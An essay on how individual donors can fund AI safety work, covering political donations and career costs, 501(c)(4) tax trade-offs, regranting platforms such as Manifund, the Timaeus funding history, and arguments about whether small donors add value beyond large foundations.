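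If "20 percent harder" means that a donor's chance of getting the job falls by a fifth, most donors lose very little. An engineer who had a 5 percent chance of ever working in the civil service loses one percentage point. A policy researcher who had a 60 percent chance loses twelve, and could lose much more if they hoped to become a political appointee. The damage is hard to undo. Giving to both parties doesn't make a donor look neutral, and the author thinks a donor making up for past gifts would need to give about five times as much to the new party and have a convincing explanation for the switch.

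Small gifts are a particularly bad choice because they hardly help the candidate, and a suspicious recruiter will see them much as they would larger ones. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* relays reports from several people in AI governance that some of their peers accidentally ruled themselves out of policy positions by giving less than $10.

Stein-Perlman reposted *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, an essay by someone else, with a note arguing that the direct effects of large donations strongly outweigh the personal costs for almost everyone. He made an exception for people who might work in a Republican administration, and suggested that anyone planning to give Democrats less than $1,000 consider giving either nothing or more than that. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* similarly argues that people seriously considering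 a policy career who are open to serving under Republicans should mostly hold off on donating, as should the few technical people who would be exceptionally good in such a job. It estimates that only one to five of the most senior technical posts will need filling at some point, so hundreds of researchers have little reason to avoid donating just in case.

That seems right for technical staff with no plans to work in government. But the 20 percent figure is one person's guess about one administration, and a later administration could screen more strictly or stop screening.

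### The risk of making AI safety partisan

A donor's gift can also affect people who gave nothing. One critic of such giving objected that every candidate with a major focus on AI safety was a Democrat. If public records show AI safety researchers giving almost entirely to Democrats, Republicans have some reason to treat AI regulation as a Democratic project. Bills that need votes from both parties would then be harder to pass, and Republican offices might be less receptive even to researchers who have never donated.

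Donors can address this by supporting Republicans too. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards, works with a Democratic, a Republican and a bipartisan super PAC. The Republican one spent about $250,000 backing Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The career-costs essay suggests that each donor pick one party and stay with it. Both parties would then receive money, and donors would keep their chances of working for their preferred party, but they would have to pass up the best candidates in the other.

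The public isn't yet clearly divided by party on AI. Bloomberg Government describes a country split over whether AI's benefits justify the investment, and quotes the view that the issue could unite populists of the left and right. But giving to both parties for the sake of balance can mean supporting candidates who care little about AI safety. One critic of Public First Action complained that it had backed conservatives with no real commitment to the issue.

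Nobody has measured how much donations polarise the issue. The risk probably depends more on the overall pattern of gifts and how prominent the donors are than on whether one engineer gives $7,000. A donor choosing between an equally promising Democrat and Republican has some reason to choose the Republican, since fewer people in the field will give to Republicans.

### Groups that can take unlimited money

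Companies and unions can give to super PACs as freely as rich individuals can, according to the FEC's *Who can and can't contribute to a nonconnected PAC*. AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and undisclosed-donor groups before the 2026 midterms, by the Campaign Legal Center's count in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That total includes money from Anthropic, which supports the safety side. Anthropic's staff also gave as individuals, supplying much of the $3.4 million that Public First's bipartisan super PAC raised in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

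Large funders can also set up 501(c)(4) groups, which don't face a private foundation's limits on lobbying. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page lists one, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, among the organizations that make the grants it recommends. According to Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying filings, the Action Fund filed two lobbying reports of $110,000 each in the second quarter of 2026. Neither report gave a subject, so the lobbying may have had nothing to do with AI, but the filings show that a funder of this size can pay for lobbying.

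Some donors still argue that people should move their gifts from 501(c)(3) charities to 501(c)(4) groups. They point out that research charities already attract very large grants. In 2025 Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI models that might act against their developers, received about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving, and the research fellowship MATS received nearly $40 million. They also argue that safety research achieves little if companies are free to ignore it, and that only legislation can make all of them use it. Most private foundations and many donor-advised funds (accounts from which donors recommend grants to charities) and employers' matching schemes avoid funding the groups that lobby for such laws, but individuals are free to fund them.

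People who make this argument often contrast two figures for federal lobbying in 2025: more than $100 million from the AI industry, and $310,000 from the largest 501(c)(4) working on AI safety. Both figures reflect real spending, but they measure different things.

The first is the little over $105 million that eleven large technology companies spent on all federal lobbying, including on subjects such as tax and competition law. OpenAI spent $2.99 million and Nvidia $4.95 million. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI that year, but it counted anyone who reported lobbying on AI even once.

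The $310,000 covers only the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and other groups also lobbied for AI safety. The Center for AI Policy, which has since closed, reported $74,165 in the second quarter of 2025 alone, according to Legis1. The Action Fund may not have been the largest of these groups, since Open Philanthropy had given Americans for Responsible Innovation, another 501(c)(4), $3 million in August 2024. If we compare the Action Fund with OpenAI instead of with eleven companies, the ratio falls from about 340 to 1 to about 10 to 1, which is still lopsided.

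Tax law also explains less of the gap than the argument implies. Under the optional test, an ordinary charity with a budget of $3.2 million could have spent the same $310,000 on lobbying. Several 501(c)(3) groups that campaign on AI risk, such as PauseAI US, have also been short of money, so part of the problem seems to be that large funders dislike advocacy of any kind. An individual can fill that gap by giving to either type of organisation.

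The contrast was out of date within months. By April 2026 Public First Action held more than $50 million, most of it from donors it hadn't named. A $10,000 gift would have added about 0.02 percent to that total. The same gift could matter a lot more to a small group trying to pay its second or third lobbyist, so the group's own budget is a better guide for donors than totals for the whole field.

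A gap in spending also doesn't show what another dollar would do. Supporters of the argument cite Nvidia, which spent seven times as much on lobbying in 2025 as in 2024. The government then loosened its controls on chip exports to China, and Congress dropped a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American buyers first. Nvidia's lobbying may well have helped, but the administration could have had its own reasons, and a company of that size has influence that a small non-profit can't buy. There is a little evidence that money, rather than people, limits the safety side. One person with five or six years of lobbying experience in Britain found only one or two suitable AI safety jobs in 6 to 12 months of looking.

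### Comparing gifts that cost the donor the same

A fair comparison also has to account for tax, because donors can deduct gifts to a charity but not gifts to a 501(c)(4). For a donor whose tax rate is 35 percent, deducting a $10,000 gift to a charity saves $3,500, so the gift costs $6,500. A $6,500 gift to a 501(c)(4) would have to do at least 1.54 times as much good per dollar (10,000 ÷ 6,500) to match it.

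For many people the threshold is lower. Since the start of 2026, US taxpayers who itemise have been able to deduct only the part of their charitable giving that exceeds 0.5 percent of their income. If the donor earns $400,000 and makes no other gifts, only $8,000 of the $10,000 is deductible, so the gift costs $7,200 and the threshold is 1.39. Somebody who earns $2 million and gives only $10,000 gets no federal deduction, so the two kinds of gift cost the same.

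Shares that have gone up in value move the threshold the other way. Suppose the $10,000 is in shares that the donor bought for $1,000 several years ago and would otherwise sell. At a 20 percent capital gains rate, the donor would owe $1,800 in tax on the sale and keep $8,200. If the donor gives the shares to a public charity instead, nobody pays the $1,800, and the donor can still deduct the full $10,000, which saves $3,500. The gift therefore costs the donor $8,200 − $3,500 = $4,700.

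What else that $4,700 could buy depends on the recipient:

- A donor can usually give shares to a 501(c)(4) without paying tax on the gain, but gets no deduction. Each $10,000 of shares then costs $8,200, so the same sacrifice buys a gift of about $5,730. The group must do 1.74 times as much good per dollar as the charity.
- A gift of shares to a candidate or PAC counts as a sale, so the donor owes the tax on the gain. The same sacrifice buys a gift of only $4,700, and the threshold rises to 2.13.

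State taxes and federal surcharges would change these numbers somewhat, and a 501(c)(4) that spends money on elections may itself owe tax on the gain. The difference matters most to employees of AI companies, who often hold shares worth many times what they paid. It matters less to donors whose shares have barely risen, or who have already given as much to charity as they can deduct.

### Undisclosed donors

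A 501(c)(4) generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly, which makes it attractive to people who worry about their careers. This also lets the group put money into elections without telling voters where it came from. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized Public First Action for this. The group had passed money to its super PACs, which must name their donors but could simply list Public First Action. Public First Action's only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million on the condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. Transformer therefore concluded that at least $5.5 million of the super PACs' money must have come from undisclosed donors.

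The group's main opponent, the industry super PAC Leading the Future, named all its donors. It also funded a 501(c)(4) that didn't name its donors, but the 501(c)(4) wasn't its main tool for influencing elections. Public First Action, meanwhile, listed "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue.

Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who had given $500,000 to one of Public First's super PACs under his own name, told Transformer that the group's use of a 501(c)(4) "seems pretty standard". He is right, and disclosure rules for AI companies serve a different purpose from rules for donors. But using a 501(c)(4) still makes it easy for opponents to attack people who are asking companies to be open. A donor who doesn't expect to need a government job can avoid this problem by giving directly to a super PAC. A donor who wants privacy can ask the 501(c)(4) to spend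 the gift only on lobbying and public education.

### Donors outside the United States

Foreign citizens may not give to candidates, parties or super PACs in any US federal, state or local election. The FEC's *Foreign nationals* (2017) makes an exception for permanent residents, and US citizens who live abroad can still give. Other foreigners may volunteer for a campaign, as long as they take no part in its decisions.

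Foreigners may also pay for advocacy about issues. In *Bluman v. FEC*, a federal court held that the ban covers money for candidates and parties, and spending that expressly calls for a candidate's election or defeat, but not spending by foreigners to argue for their views on policy. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2012. A researcher in London can therefore help a US 501(c)(4) lobby for an AI bill, but should get the group's assurance that the gift won't go into its election work. If the researcher pays no US tax, they lose no US deduction by choosing a 501(c)(4) over an American charity, but they may lose tax relief at home if the money would otherwise have gone to a British charity.

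## Backing projects that are small, new or urgent

A large foundation could pay a student's $600 fare to a conference, or give someone $20,000 to leave a job and try out an idea. It usually won't, because finding out whether the student is any good would cost more than the fare. A colleague who already knows the student can agree and send the money the same day. If the work goes well, a large funder can take over later with a much better idea of what it is paying for.

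It can make sense for an individual donor to fund a $20,000 request even when a large foundation was right to ignore it.

### Why large funders set minimums

Checking a grant costs roughly the same whatever its size. If a foundation spent $10,000 of staff time checking each grant, for example, that would equal half of a $20,000 grant but only 1 percent of a $1 million grant. A donor who knows the applicant might spend two hours, worth perhaps $200.

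Let *g* be the size of the grant and *c* the fixed cost of checking it, with *v* as before and the foundation's next-best grant again worth 1. The foundation spends *g* + *c* to get *v* × *g*, so it should make the grant only if

*g* > *c* / (*v* − 1)

If *c* is $10,000, a project worth 1.5 per dollar must need more than $20,000 to justify a grant, and a project worth 1.1 must need more than $100,000. For the donor with $200 of costs, the minimum for the project worth 1.5 falls to $400.

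Foundations also can't hire good grantmakers quickly, which pushes the minimum grant size up further. A grantmaker may have time to check either a $1 million grant that does 1.5 times as much good per dollar as the next-best use of the money, or a $20,000 grant that does 3 times as much. They should choose the large one, because its advantage over the next-best use is equivalent to an extra $500,000 spent on that use, compared with $40,000 for the small one.

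Large funders do have minimums of this kind. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, put a typical first grant at $200,000 to $2 million a year. It said smaller projects should ideally apply to other funders first, but could come back if turned down. Longview rarely considers grants below $200,000, according to Manifund (2025). In 2023 a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund expected that if most of its grantees applied to Open Philanthropy instead, they would either wait many months or quickly hear that nobody had time to assess them.

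Large funders do sometimes consider small or urgent requests. In its 2025 *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy welcomed requests as small as quick money for API credits, which pay for the use of AI models. Coefficient Giving also has a separate programme for individuals who want to study or change career. A donor should ask whether the applicant has tried these options before assuming that nobody else will pay.

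Vetting an applicant takes little time only if the donor already knows them. Todd's earlier article, *Despite billions of extra funding*, urged people who give $200,000 to $2 million a year to pick an area and spend one or two days a month on research. For someone who earns $200,000 a year, a day and a half a month is worth about $14,000 a year. That is reasonable for someone giving away $500,000, but not for someone giving $10,000, because the time would be worth more than the donation.

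### What colleagues know

People who work on AI risk see their colleagues' work long before any grantmaker does. They have read the drafts and know whether the last project was finished. This is largely why Levin thinks they should make at least some of their donations within the field. He recognises that they might prefer to give to global health or animal welfare, whether to hedge against being wrong about AI, to show good faith or for morale. He suggests they work out how much they would need to give for those purposes and give the rest to AI safety.

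Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because their specialised knowledge or personal contacts let them notice a few good opportunities. That seems plausible, but it also means that a donor's advantage runs out after three or four gifts to people they know well, because they then have to judge strangers and have less practice at it than a foundation's staff.

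Personal knowledge also comes mixed with friendship and self-interest. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, used $250,000 of his Manifund budget to support a new publication by the Center, which he went on to edit. In a review for Manifund, *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson (2025) thought this was a reasonable use of money but a poor use of the programme, since anyone who likes the Center's work can donate to it directly. Hendrycks objected to the example. Manifund had published the grant, so others could debate it, but nobody reviews a private gift unless the donor asks them to. It's worth asking someone who knows the work and has no stake in it.

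### How long applicants wait

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a fast route for grants, described in *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. About 40 people, called speculators, can approve grants from a combined budget of roughly $20 million without waiting for the main round. The table compares this route with three others, using the funders' own figures.

| Route | Published time | What the figure leaves out |
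|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance call, closed January 2026 | Up to three weeks for a short first form, then up to three for a full proposal | The grant investigation that follows |
| Long-Term Future Fund, early 2025 round | About six weeks from deadline to decision, with payment in April | Any wait for the round to open |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, speculation grants, 2025 | As little as one week, with no fixed limit | The time it takes to interest a speculator |
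| Manifund regrants, 2025 | Under a week from recommendation to money in the bank | The time the regrantor takes to decide |

Coefficient Giving's response times are targets, and it expected to answer most applicants sooner. For another call, on AI for forecasting, it aimed to reply in six to eight weeks. The Long-Term Future Fund set a deadline of 15 February 2025 and planned to announce its decisions by 31 March. Applicants could use a fast-track form, but the fund warned that this lowered their chances. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, may have a different timetable.

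A fund that usually responds quickly can still keep some applicants waiting a very long time. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* reports that the fund's median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, but that the mean over its whole history was 54 days. Its author, who had worked on the fund, didn't think the fund could reliably answer urgent requests in time.

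Large funders can be quick when the sum is large enough. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Under the AI governance call, an applicant for $200,000 could wait that long just to learn whether an investigation would begin.

How much a delay matters depends on what the money is for. A travel grant is worthless once the conference is over. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists $600 to present a poster at an AI safety conference in Tokyo and $500 for emergency travel to an event in New York. Gaps in salaries are more serious, because people find other jobs and may not come back. Apart Research, which helps technical people start publishing safety research, appealed for money because its funding was due to end in June 2025, and regrantors gave it $115,000 that month.

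Sometimes a donor can fund one person who is deciding what to do next. In October 2023 Joel Becker, a regrantor, learned that Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness, was unsure whether to ask for the modest support he needed for a research project. Becker paid Long $7,200 to spend five weeks on the research instead of applying for jobs. About a year later, Long founded Eleos AI, which studies the welfare of AI systems.

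For most research projects, waiting for funding only delays the start. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) argues that even three months matter a lot, citing a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead when it fully automates AI research. But starting earlier helps only if it leads to earlier results. If the team runs out of money three months sooner and then has to wait for its next grant, the donor has mostly just shifted the delay to later.

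### Todd's angel donors

Todd compares people who give this way to angel investors, who put early money into start-ups. His "angel donors" look for promising new groups that Open Philanthropy could easily miss and that need less than about $250,000. They pay for the groups' early work and then pass them on to Open Philanthropy to scale up.

Helping a group get money from a large funder can be worth as much as paying for its early work. Suppose a donor gives $20,000 to a project that is only as good as the large funder's next-best grant, which we value at 1 per dollar. The gift also raises the chance that the large funder later gives the group $500,000 by 10 percentage points, and that grant would be worth 1.2 per dollar. Only the extra 0.2 counts, because the large funder would otherwise have spent the $500,000 on something worth 1 per dollar. The gift therefore adds 0.1 × $500,000 × 0.2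 = $10,000 of value to the original $20,000, which makes it worth 1.5 per dollar. If the large funder would have found the group anyway, the gift does not add the extra $10,000.

Angels have to move first, but funders often hold back in the hope that another will pay, which Manifund calls "funder chicken". In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker says he sometimes made small grants to signal interest, partly to break these stand-offs, but avoided ideas so obvious that he expected others to fund them. Both rules are sensible, but they conflict when everybody likes a project and nobody has funded it yet.

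The Survival and Flourishing Fund can reward speculators for funding projects before its main rounds. In its own example, a speculator with a budget of $200,000 approves $50,000 for an institute, leaving $150,000. If the next main round recommends money for the same institute, the fund subtracts the $50,000 from that amount, so the early grant works as an advance. The round's assessors also judge how much good the early grant did. If they think it did as much good as $33,000 of the round's best spending, and Tallinn, who pays for the programme, has in effect set a multiplier of three, the speculator's budget rises by $99,000 to $249,000.

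Private donors don't have their money replenished this way, however well the group does. A reader of Manifund's article suggested that large funders should use part of their larger grant to repay whoever funded the group first. This would make small donors more willing to fund groups that Coefficient Giving is likely to support later.

### How regranting works

Regranting platforms let people with good contacts and little money act as angels. On Manifund the process is roughly this:

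1. A donor gives to the whole programme or to a particular regrantor's budget. Manifund asks large donors to add 5 percent for its own costs.
2. The regrantor, usually someone who works in AI safety, finds a project or picks one from the public applications, and recommends a grant.
3. Manifund has the recipient sign an agreement and sends the money.
4. The project's page shows the amount and usually the regrantor's reasons, and other people can add to the grant.

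In the funding cycle that began in April 2025, regrantors made 146 grants worth $2.0 million, or about $14,000 each. At the illustrative $10,000 of staff time per grant, checking them would have cost a foundation nearly $1.5 million. But a quarter of the money went to two organisations, Lightcone and the research group Forethought, so regrantors don't only fund small projects.

The public pages help other donors find projects, and sometimes donors give more than was requested. Gavin Leech asked for between $8,000 and $17,000 to write a review of AI safety research in 2024. Two regrantors gave $9,000, other donors on the site gave $12,000, and Open Philanthropy added $5,000 after one of its staff read about the proposal. The total was $26,000, by Richardson's figures. Leech put the surplus towards the next year's edition.

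Donors with at least $50,000 can also join Manifund as regrantors and direct their own money. A donor with $5,000 and no particular contacts would probably do better to add it to a good regrantor's budget. Some people think specialised funds make individual donors unnecessary for small, new or urgent projects.

### One grant from first contact to $160 million

Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside neural networks as they train, is a well-documented example of a research group whose early grant led to institutional funding.

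In 2023 Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues asked on Manifund for money to spend six months testing a new research agenda. They wanted to know whether neural networks acquire much of their structure in sudden shifts, which researchers could then look for. They had no other funding, but had sent similar requests to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and to Lightspeed Grants. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher with a Manifund budget, knew Hoogland from mentoring him through the MATS fellowship.

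Another regrantor, Rachel Weinberg, offered to add 10 percent to what others gave. Hubinger took up her offer and became the main funder. With contributions from two more regrantors, the total reached $143,200. A single donor with $20,000 would have covered less than a month of the project.

In October 2023 the team launched Timaeus as an organisation and wrote that it could use another $500,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $455,000 later that autumn. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records a grant of $1,557,000 in January 2025, seventeen months after the team's first funding. Manifund gives a higher figure for that year, $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving. In June 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, whose founders also include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving committed $108 million to the new group, plus $52 million that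 depends on its hiring and its need for computing power.

Hoogland says the first grant let the team start months earlier. He is also "pretty sure" it played a significant role in winning later money, because other funders could see who was backing the work and why. Richardson thought the team would probably have found the money anyway, a view that deserves some weight because Richardson works for the platform that made the grant and had every reason to claim more. If Richardson is right, the $143,200 mostly let the team start a few months earlier, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid that same autumn, apparently on an application it already had. Timaeus is one of Manifund's greatest successes, so it's a poor guide to how often early projects get this far.

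### Getting money to a person

US donors who pay a researcher directly usually get no tax deduction. At a 35 percent tax rate, the researcher therefore has to do 1.54 times as much good per dollar as a charity to match it, the same threshold as for a 501(c)(4). Most donor-advised funds pay only established charities, so money already in one usually can't go directly to a researcher.

A fiscal sponsor can solve both problems. This is an existing charity that accepts the donation, takes legal responsibility for it and passes it to the project. Timaeus used one called Ashgro. If a sponsor keeps 5 percent of a $10,000 gift, the project receives $9,500. The gift costs the donor $6,500 after the tax deduction, so the project gets $1.46 for each dollar the donor gives up. At this tax rate, the sponsor would have to keep 35 percent to cancel out the deduction.

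The time it takes to arrange sponsorship can be a bigger problem than the fee, because the recipient has to find a sponsor that will accept the project and then agree terms with it. Some grant programmes arrange sponsorship in advance. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* offered it through Hack Club Bank to applicants who needed it, and Manifund handles sponsorship for its regrantors. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ran a grants round in 2021 and found that "sending money is terrible". He had Manifund make the payments in later rounds, according to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*.

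The donor should probably pay a $600 fare directly. Giving up the deduction costs $210 at a 35 percent tax rate, and a sponsor may not finish the paperwork before the conference is over.

### When the second grant doesn't come

Someone who leaves a job for a six-month grant has to start applying for the next one after about three months, often before they have much to show. Even Timaeus struggled with this. Its second Manifund request, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, sought $670,000 to fund four projects and extend its funding from six months to about a year. It received $80,680, or 12 percent.

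Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) reports that the group never started one of the four projects and didn't build its planned detector for hidden "backdoors" in AI models, partly because of the shortfall and partly because its priorities changed. Other funders kept the group going. A researcher working alone has fewer people to ask for money. One reader who wrote to the Long-Term Future Fund had the impression that few independent researchers had received a second or third grant from it, though this impression is old and not based on a count.

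An early grant can make the next one harder to get. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warns applicants that a speculation grant can hurt their reputation if the main round's assessors later think badly of it. If a first donor stops giving without publicly explaining why, other funders may also take that as a bad sign, even if the donor has just run out of money.

Donors can reduce this risk by funding people for longer. A donor with $40,000 could support two people for six months each or one person for a year. The longer grant gives the recipient much more security but tests only one idea. A donor could also promise two extra months of pay if another funder's decision comes late, which gives the researcher less reason to take another job while waiting. The donor must keep that money in reserve but may never spend it.

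## The case that individual donors have little advantage

Todd estimated that effective altruism had about $46 billion committed to it by late 2021. Some people on ordinary incomes wondered whether there was any point in giving, and Todd wrote his article on small donors to reassure them. The best-argued reply came from Applied Divinity Studies, a pseudonymous blogger who tried to "red-team" the article, or look for its weak points.

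### The exchange of 2021

Todd imagined a donor giving $1,000 to a research centre that Open Philanthropy also supported. Either the centre ends up with $1,000 more, which does about as much good as Open Philanthropy's last $1,000, or Open Philanthropy gives the centre $1,000 less and spends it on something similar. Either way, the donor does about as much good per dollar as a professional foundation without doing any research, and can sometimes do better through capped political donations or small grants to people they know.

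Applied Divinity Studies disputed this on four grounds:

- Large funders had probably paid for the best work already. If Open Philanthropy had passed on a project, a small donor should wonder what was wrong with it. If Open Philanthropy had funded it, the donor should wonder why it needed more.
- Good ideas reach large funders. Anyone who spots a neglected project can write about it publicly, and Open Philanthropy's staff will probably hear of it.
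- Donors can't settle the matter by asking. A foundation that plans to fill a charity's whole budget has a reason to keep quiet, because small donors would then give nothing.
- Money that a small donor frees up doesn't get spent. Todd himself estimated that the movement was giving away only about 1 percent of its capital a year.

The last point weakens the case for individual donors the most. It means that *w*, the value of the large funder's next-best use of a dollar, is zero in the funging formula. If a donor gives to a project worth 1.5 per dollar and the large funder cuts its grant by 80 percent of the gift, each dollar given is then worth 0.3 instead of 1.1.

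Todd answered that large funders intend to spend the money eventually. In his toy model, funders have $10 billion. The first $1 billion spent does 1,000 units of good per dollar, and the next $10 billion does 100. Another $1 million from small donors does 100 units per dollar, which is below the funders' average of 190 but equal to their last dollar. Funders later spend the money a small donor frees up, and their bar for grants falls very slightly.

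One reader objected that work on AI risk might be too urgent to delay, since private spending on AI research had been growing by 27 percent a year. If a delayed dollar does half as much good, *w* is 0.5 and the gift in the example is worth 0.7. On Todd's answer, then, small donors' gifts still do substantial good, but less per dollar than the large funder's.

Some of these premises hold less well now. FTX's founders, the other big source of money in 2021, were bankrupt a year later. Good Ventures' exits in 2024 showed that Open Philanthropy's staff could know about a project, like it and still be unable to fund it. Spending has also risen. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, up more than 50 percent from 2024.

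The premise about idle money has held up better. In 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, Muehlhauser says that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars sitting in an account for another year. If a donor gives to a group that Coefficient Giving already supports, Coefficient Giving may therefore cut its own grant and leave more money unspent. This can't happen when the donor funds something Coefficient Giving would never have supported. Applied Divinity Studies recommended gifts of that kind, to individuals the donor knows and to work too odd for a foundation. Todd agreed with most of that advice, though he didn't think grants with reputational problems were an important category.

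### A good gift compared with a good job

Even a very well-chosen gift is small. At the top of Todd's 2025 range, a $10,000 gift does as much good as $30,000 of Good Ventures' next-best grants. By comparison, Muehlhauser thinks a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in their first year.

The new grantmaker doesn't deserve credit for all of the $30 million. Suppose the runner-up would have moved 90 percent as much, so that hiring the better candidate gets $3 million out a year sooner, and that a grant loses 5 percent of its value if it's delayed a year. The better candidate's first year is then worth $150,000, or five of those gifts, not counting any improvement in the choice of grants. The $30 million figure comes from an employer that wants applicants, and very few donors could get the job. But a donor who could get it, or something comparable,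 should consider that before deciding where to send $10,000.

Todd never disputed this. He used numbers he said he had made up to put earning money to donate at perhaps the 98th percentile of useful things a person might do, and the best direct work at the 99.5th to 99.9th.

Most people don't have to choose between donating and working on AI safety themselves. A safety researcher who gives away $10,000 can still do their research. The two compete only in some cases, such as when a political donation would keep the donor out of a government job, or when the donor could have lived on the money during a year of unfunded work. Applied Divinity Studies recommended using savings to fund such a year rather than donating them.

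Giving and direct work also compete when someone takes a job for its salary. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* describes Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who earned $250,000 at Google and gave away half, enough to pay nearly two non-profit chief executives at $65,000 each. He left in 2022 to work on detecting pandemics through wastewater, and now expects most of his impact to come from that work. For other people, giving will be the better choice, depending on how much they can earn and how well they would do the direct work. 80,000 Hours suggests asking organisations whether they would rather have the person's work or their donations. An engineer who could give a group $125,000 a year should stay in their current job if the group thinks hiring them would be worth $50,000 a year more than hiring the next applicant.

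A commenter on Todd's article applied the argument to small donors as a group. The commenter said they gave about a tenth as much as Good Ventures and FTX's founders, so they would have to be ten times as effective per dollar to matter as much. That comparison might affect which donors a charity's fundraisers call first, but it doesn't help someone with $10,000 decide what to do with it.

I think the scale argument therefore succeeds as career advice and mostly fails as an argument about donations.

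 It leaves open who should pay for a $20,000 project that no foundation will look at.

### Funds and advisers that fill the same gaps

Any small, quick and well-connected funder has many of the advantages usually credited to individual donors. Among specialist funders, the Transformative AI Fund takes small applications, regrantors on Manifund are well connected, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators can approve a grant within a week.

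Advisers can also refer projects that their main funder won't pay for to other donors, as Muehlhauser's team did with right-of-centre AI policy work. He wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for this work, but that after years of searching he had found too few projects good enough to recommend. If he was right, a $10,000 gift to one of the few good projects mostly replaced $10,000 that another donor would have given.

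Habryka replied that the other funders turned down most of what Open Philanthropy sent them, though he wouldn't be very surprised if they accepted 60 percent. He also thought Muehlhauser's team had never met most of the people who could do this work. Neither man published a list of referrals, so outsiders can't check how many were accepted. The money available from other donors has grown since then. Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025 across all its causes, more than double the year before.

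Stein-Perlman takes the argument further in *Stop asking “how good is this” to decide between donation opportunities*. He writes that if his team does its job, it will fully fund any opportunity well above its bar, with or without a particular donor. Donors are therefore wrong to ask which of the team's recommendations is best, because a gift to one frees up money for the others.

He allows some exceptions. Legal caps stop his team from directing as much money to a candidate as it would like, it can't be sure of funding opportunities that are very urgent, sensitive or unusual, and a donor's tax situation or identity can make them better placed to give than others. He sets the bar at roughly $700 million per 1 percent improvement in the future for US political gifts, and $3 billion for gifts to 501(c)(3) charities. He doesn't derive either figure in the post. Together they imply that the last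 political dollar does about 4.3 times as much good as the last charitable one, well above the highest tax threshold worked out earlier, 2.13. He values a donor's first $50,000 or so of political giving each year even more highly, because it can go to candidates whom richer donors can't support any further.

All this requires donors to trust the adviser. One small donor replied that, on the first day of a campaign, someone in Stein-Perlman's circle had urged them to press a friend for more money without mentioning that the campaign had already raised so much that further gifts mattered much less. The donor kept giving but became less willing to defer. Stein-Perlman had already said in the discussion that his team usually sets a target and stops recommending a politician once the target is met, and a colleague repeated this in reply to the donor.

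*We need unhobbled donors* (2026) makes the best case for individual donors over these institutions. It argues that pooled funds and advisers average out their donors' views, so projects that only a few people believe in go unfunded. Large funders also often take three to six months to decide, and many won't fund 501(c)(4) groups or put their names to a public campaign. The essay claims that bold individuals can have "orders of magnitude more impact" than large grantmakers, but it gives no calculation, and its author admits being less sure about magnitudes.

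Averaging people's views is a drawback mainly for funds that decide by consensus. A single speculator or regrantor can approve a project that everyone else dislikes. Donors who want variety could split their money among several regrantors with different views.

Private knowledge is harder to pass on. A donor who has worked with an applicant for two years might value their project at 2 units of value per dollar. A regrantor who hears this second-hand will reasonably discount it, perhaps to 1.3, and reject the project if their bar is 1.5. The project then goes unfunded unless the donor pays for it. If the specialised funds have enough money and work as intended, an individual donor acting alone may have no advantages left except capped political gifts and this kind of knowledge.

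### What a refusal tells a donor

Private knowledge can also mislead. The donor knows the applicant, but may not know that three funders have already said no, or why.

*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, by a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, describes anonymised applications that a funder had rejected, many of which later got money from somebody else. One academic proposed a new line of safety research, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told the fund that it was already common there. Another applicant had taken an earlier grant, produced nothing and never explained why. Perhaps the most common problem was that an earlier grant had led to mediocre work. Some donors said they had funded projects because they were confident the fund would do so and they could do it faster, but in several cases the fund had already turned the project down.

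Funders rarely publish their reasons for rejecting a project. The reasons may rest on confidential information, a public rejection can hurt an applicant with little power, and other funders might copy a judgement that was only a guess. An individual donor therefore can't easily tell whether funders never looked at a project or rejected it for a good reason, a bad reason or one the donor doesn't care about.

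Projects that a careful funder has rejected are worth much less on average than the full pool. Suppose there are 100 projects, half worth 2 per dollar and half worth 0.5, for an average of 1.25. A careful funder assesses them all and rejects 20 percent of the good ones and 80 percent of the bad ones. The 50 rejected projects, 10 good and 40 bad, are worth only 0.8 on average. If a second funder assesses those 50 independently and rejects good and bad projects at the same rates, the ones it rejects are worth about 0.59 on average. If the second funder just copies the first, its rejections add no information and the average stays at 0.8.

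| Reason for the refusal | Evidence about the work | Average value per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Law | None | 1.25 |
| Capacity | None if nobody assessed it, a little if staff skimmed it | 1.25 or slightly less |
| Reputation | Little about results, but a warning of harm to others | 1.25 minus that harm |
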